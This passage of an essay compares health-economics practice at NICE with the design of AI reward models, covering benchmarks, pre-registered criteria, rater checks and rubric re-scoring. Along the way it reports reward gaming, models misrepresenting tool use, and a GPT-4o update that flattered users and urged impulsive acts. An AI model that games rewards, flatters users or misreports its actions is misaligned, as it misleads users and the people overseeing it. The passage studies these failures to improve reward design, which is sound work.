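The objection is therefore correct that both measures create incentives for gaming, but the evidence for rapid exploitation comes from AI. Biz and colleagues kept prices fixed when they re-ran NICE's decisions, so their results can't show how strongly companies will respond to the new weights.

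## Which practices from health economics could reward designers use?

Health economists never agreed on which method gives the right utility, but they developed practices for working with numbers they could not fully trust. Reward designers could use many of these practices. AI researchers have already proposed or adopted some, and the main argument for the others so far is the analogy with health economics.

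### A standard format

NICE requires every company to submit one standard analysis, the reference case, and lets it add others. The closest equivalent in AI is a benchmark, a shared test that ranks models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. A reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. On 102 of the prompts, several answers are right, as when the user asks for a colour of the rainbow. For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a bigger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

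Malik and colleagues tried AI judges in two formats, picking the best of four answers and rating each answer alone, and reported whichever worked better for each judge. This is a fair way to find out what a judge can do, but it ranks each judge on its own best format, as if every drug company could choose between the standard gamble and the time trade-off. By analogy with NICE's rule, the main ranking could use one declared format and show the other result beside it. This would take almost no extra work, since the researchers ran both.

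No format suits every task, but a standard only has to make results comparable. Separate scores worked better for checking whether answers followed instructions, and comparisons worked better for judging personalised answers. A developer with a good reason could still train on a format other than the standard one. A more serious problem is that the top-scoring reward model does not always train the best chatbot, as Malik and colleagues found. Results could drop sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families. A standard test therefore needs to include some training.

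Developers can also keep several reward models and see where they disagree. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who liked concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices correctly predicted 46.9% of new choices, which is worse than chance, while separate models for three clusters of raters predicted 67.9%. This is weak evidence for real systems, because the researchers gave the raters conflicting tastes and never trained a chatbot on the rewards.

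### Criteria set in advance

Rowen and colleagues decided how they would choose a statistical model before they saw what weights each one gave. OpenAI similarly fixed its forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave before looking at how often the released model did. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in users' past conversations and an AI grader checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools.

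Fixing the tests in advance made a disappointing result visible in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The team had predicted that its simulation-based forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. They did so in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Among categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they won in 8 of 11, but an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed.

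OpenAI registered forecasts, not a rule for choosing between rewards. Applying registration to that choice is an inference from the health study. For example, a developer might record in advance that it will use the reward model that agrees most often with doctors on 500 new answers, provided a short training run with that model does not make the chatbot less accurate.

The developer can break such a rule if a problem arises that nobody foresaw, but has to record that it did so and why. Without a rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer tried ten reward models and kept the one it liked.

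### Checking the raters

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether raters' judgements stay the same when a question is repeated, reworded or shown with its options in a different order. Developers have to plan for these checks, because in the most widely used datasets the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. Repeating 2% of 50,000 comparisons would add only 1,000 judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeats would help, but they don't know how many are enough.

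Repeated ratings cannot detect raters who consistently apply different meanings. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Designers have to talk to the raters to find this out, as Robinson, Dolan and Williams did after their health survey.

Ghafouri and colleagues defend these practices against the objection that a statistical model can allow for each rater's inconsistency without them. They reply that different failures need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer or give it less weight if the rater has no opinion, but should improve the question if its wording determines the answer. It is also hard to tell a careless rater from a consistent one with unusual tastes unless some questions are repeated.

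Outsiders checked the data for the new UK value set during the study, while the researchers could still correct the interviewing. Reward designers could likewise have an independent reviewer check the first 5% of raters' judgements, and give that reviewer the power to pause collection.

The closest AI practice concerns finished models. OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use 100,000 public conversations to forecast its models' misbehaviour. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations, so outsiders can learn something without the company's data. To check raters, however, they would need to see the raters' judgements. Developers may object that this would reveal trade secrets, but a confidentiality agreement could address that concern. NICE already works with confidential drug prices.

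AI raters could also be allowed to withdraw answers at the end of a session, as people could in the UK study. They might withdraw the hardest judgements and leave the reward model with only easy ones, so the developer should record which answers they withdraw. If raters withdraw 2% of their answers about cooking and 20% of those about politics, the political questions probably need revising.

### Re-scoring old outputs

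Before NICE changed its weights, researchers re-ran 39 past decisions with the new weights. OpenAI's simulation also reuses past data, but it changes the model and keeps the graders fixed. A reward designer following the NICE example would keep the answers fixed and change the reward.

Suppose a developer wants to replace a reward model trained on comparisons with rubrics. It has 1,000 old medical prompts, each with four stored answers of different kinds. For every prompt, it records which answer each reward scores highest. (The numbers are invented.)

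| Kind of answer | Favourite under comparisons | Favourite under rubrics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 240 | 150 | −90 |
| Long and thorough | 310 | 520 | +210 |
| Warm and reassuring | 330 | 180 | −150 |
| Open about uncertainty | 120 | 150 | +30 |

Long answers gain the most, and reassuring ones lose the most. The net gain for long answers is 210 prompts, because they became the favourite for 270 and stopped being the favourite for 60. The developer shows doctors both answers for 100 of the 270 prompts, without saying which reward chose which answer. If the doctors prefer the old favourite in 65 of the 100 cases, most of the long answers' gain is probably not an improvement.

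The developer then looks for the cause. *CDRRM* (2026) warns that automatically written rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. A rubric might give separate credit for "lists warning signs", "explains when to see a doctor" and "mentions symptoms of an emergency", so one paragraph earns credit three times. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a reward that shows how much each criterion contributed to a score, which would make the overlap easier to spot.

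Rubrics can also miss things. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found that they tend to describe what a good answer contains more than what it should avoid. In its example, a chemistry rubric gives nine points for mentioning that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets no extra credit. It would not lose points either, even though sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The paper proposes comparing answers during training and writing new criteria from the differences. *RightDiff* (2026) also builds its criteria from the differences between two answers, so a developer may not have to choose between comparisons and rubrics.

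The strongest objection to re-scoring is that the stored answers come from a model trained on the old reward. Training on the new reward will produce answers that aren't among them, including some that exploit that reward. The developer can reduce this problem by training a small model on the rubrics, adding its answers to the stored ones and repeating the comparison.

OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the behaviour of tools, and less to the age of the conversations. The smaller effect of age is mildly encouraging for developers who want to reuse old prompts.

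### Versions and conversions

AI developers already keep dated versions of the rules they want models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to its rules, the Model Spec, in September, October and December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI also said it would publish new versions and test prompts in a public repository. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is dated January 2026, and anyone may reuse it. These documents describe intended behaviour but do not record the reward used to train a particular model, whereas a published value set records every weight used to calculate a QALY.

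Progress is hard to measure without careful versioning of the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that newer models follow the rules better than older ones, but that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules written later. Scoring each model against both the rules of its own time and the latest rules would separate improvements in the models from changes in the rules.

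Conversions need more preparation. NICE tells companies with data from the three-level questionnaire to convert it to the new five-level values, and specifies the formula and dataset to use. The conversion relies on data from people who filled in both questionnaires. Similarly, whenever a rating format changes, reward designers could have raters judge a sample of the same answers in both the old and new formats.

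*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric verdicts can be converted into a preference between two answers, but the preference doesn't show which criteria the winner met. Knowing only that the long answer about the baby's fever won, a developer couldn't tell that it failed to recommend urgent care. Developers should therefore store the verdict on each criterion, even if they train on a single score.

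The curves that economists fitted to relate ratings to trade-offs varied too much between studies to be reliable. Conversions between AI feedback formats may be no better, and new models will write new kinds of answers. Designers could at least measure the error by collecting a fresh sample each time the model changes.

### Room for human judgement

A NICE committee can depart from the ICER if it has reasons. OpenAI learned the value of this discretion in April 2025, when it mistakenly released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

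OpenAI's tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, began withdrawing it within days and described the release as "the wrong call". It promised to block future releases over qualitative concerns even when the quantitative results look good.

The case also shows the weakness of relying on judgement. OpenAI's managers were already free to overrule the numbers, but they rejected the testers' warnings instead. A fixed rule based on the user trial would also have led them to release the update. Requiring written reasons for rejecting a tester's warning might help, although that is an inference from NICE's practice. Better evidence would help too. OpenAI had no test for flattery before release, and a table showing which kinds of answer scored higher under the new mix of rewards might have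 helped testers turn a vague feeling into a specific objection.

### Where the institutions differ

A company that wants England's health service to pay for its drug has to follow NICE's methods. AI has no equivalent of NICE. OpenAI's staff approve its rules, Anthropic writes its own, and researchers choose which benchmarks to use. A common format would spread only if people found it useful, so starting with a standard inside one company is more realistic.

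AI developers also change their systems much faster. OpenAI tries to write its rules no more than about three months ahead of what its models do, whereas the new UK weights took three years from the first interviews to adoption. Developers need quick checks they can repeat often, but they can also correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

A chatbot's outputs are harder to cover because no list like the EQ-5D's five dimensions includes everything it might write. Re-scoring can therefore find problems only in the kinds of answer it includes. OpenAI says its simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

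Finally, NICE's committee considers each result before it affects patients. A reward, however, changes the model many times during training without anyone reviewing the individual scores. People can intervene before training, between runs or before release, but errors in the reward still take effect earlier than errors in a value set do.

### Standards that outlive their values

One risk with standards is that they can stay in use after they become outdated. The weights from the 1993 survey were used until 2026, although NICE considered them unlikely to reflect what people now value. Strict checking helped to keep them in use, because NICE rejected the first replacement after an audit.

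*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar problem in RLHF. Raters' judgements reflect their views at one point in time, and the reward doesn't update as society changes. Frequent releases don't solve this if each new model learns from the same comparisons. NICE cites research that recommends updating value sets periodically. By analogy, a developer could give its preference data an expiry date and put a sample of the old questions to new raters every year.

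New data can also be a problem because, according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people form some of their preferences through their interactions with AI. If chatbots teach users to expect flattery, next year's raters may favor it more, and a reward updated with their ratings would reinforce that preference.

### Are preferences the right target?

All these practices aim to measure preferences better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, and expected utility theory describes how to act on preferences consistently but not which ones are worth acting on. A single reward also assumes that people can weigh all their values against each other, but some choices, such as between two careers, may have no best option.

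Preferences also change. People may adapt to bad circumstances, as some dialysis patients may. One response is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for changes that come from learning, but point out that people sometimes change their values without becoming better informed. In those cases, it is unclear whether an AI system should serve the earlier or the later preferences.

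Adding up many people's preferences also doesn't settle what an AI should do. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, and their answers might measure enjoyment accurately, but the copyright holders have a claim too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a superficial taste the same way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train each system to meet standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would admit when it doesn't know what a person wants, leave hard choices to them and refuse to help them hurt others. They still consider a reward reasonable for limited tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people can usually say how much one thing matters relative to another.

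Defenders of current practice can reply that raters already apply standards, because developers ask them which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that such judgements are useful evidence about a standard. The objection therefore changes what the data mean more than how developers collect them, but it gives developers a reason to ignore some preferences, such as a majority's liking for flattery.

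The measurement problem remains too. Someone has to decide whether an answer meets the standard and how much helpfulness is worth a small risk of harm, and those judgements may depend on how the question is asked. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects aggregated preferences as a target, and proposes building on what people want from AI when they reflect on it. But researchers would have to ask people about that too, and choose how to ask.

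Deciding who sets the standard is harder. OpenAI takes public feedback on its rules, but its own staff approve them, so the rules are far from an agreement among everyone affected. Health economists faced a similar choice. NICE bases its weights on preferences that the public express in interviews, but adds its own rules about severity.
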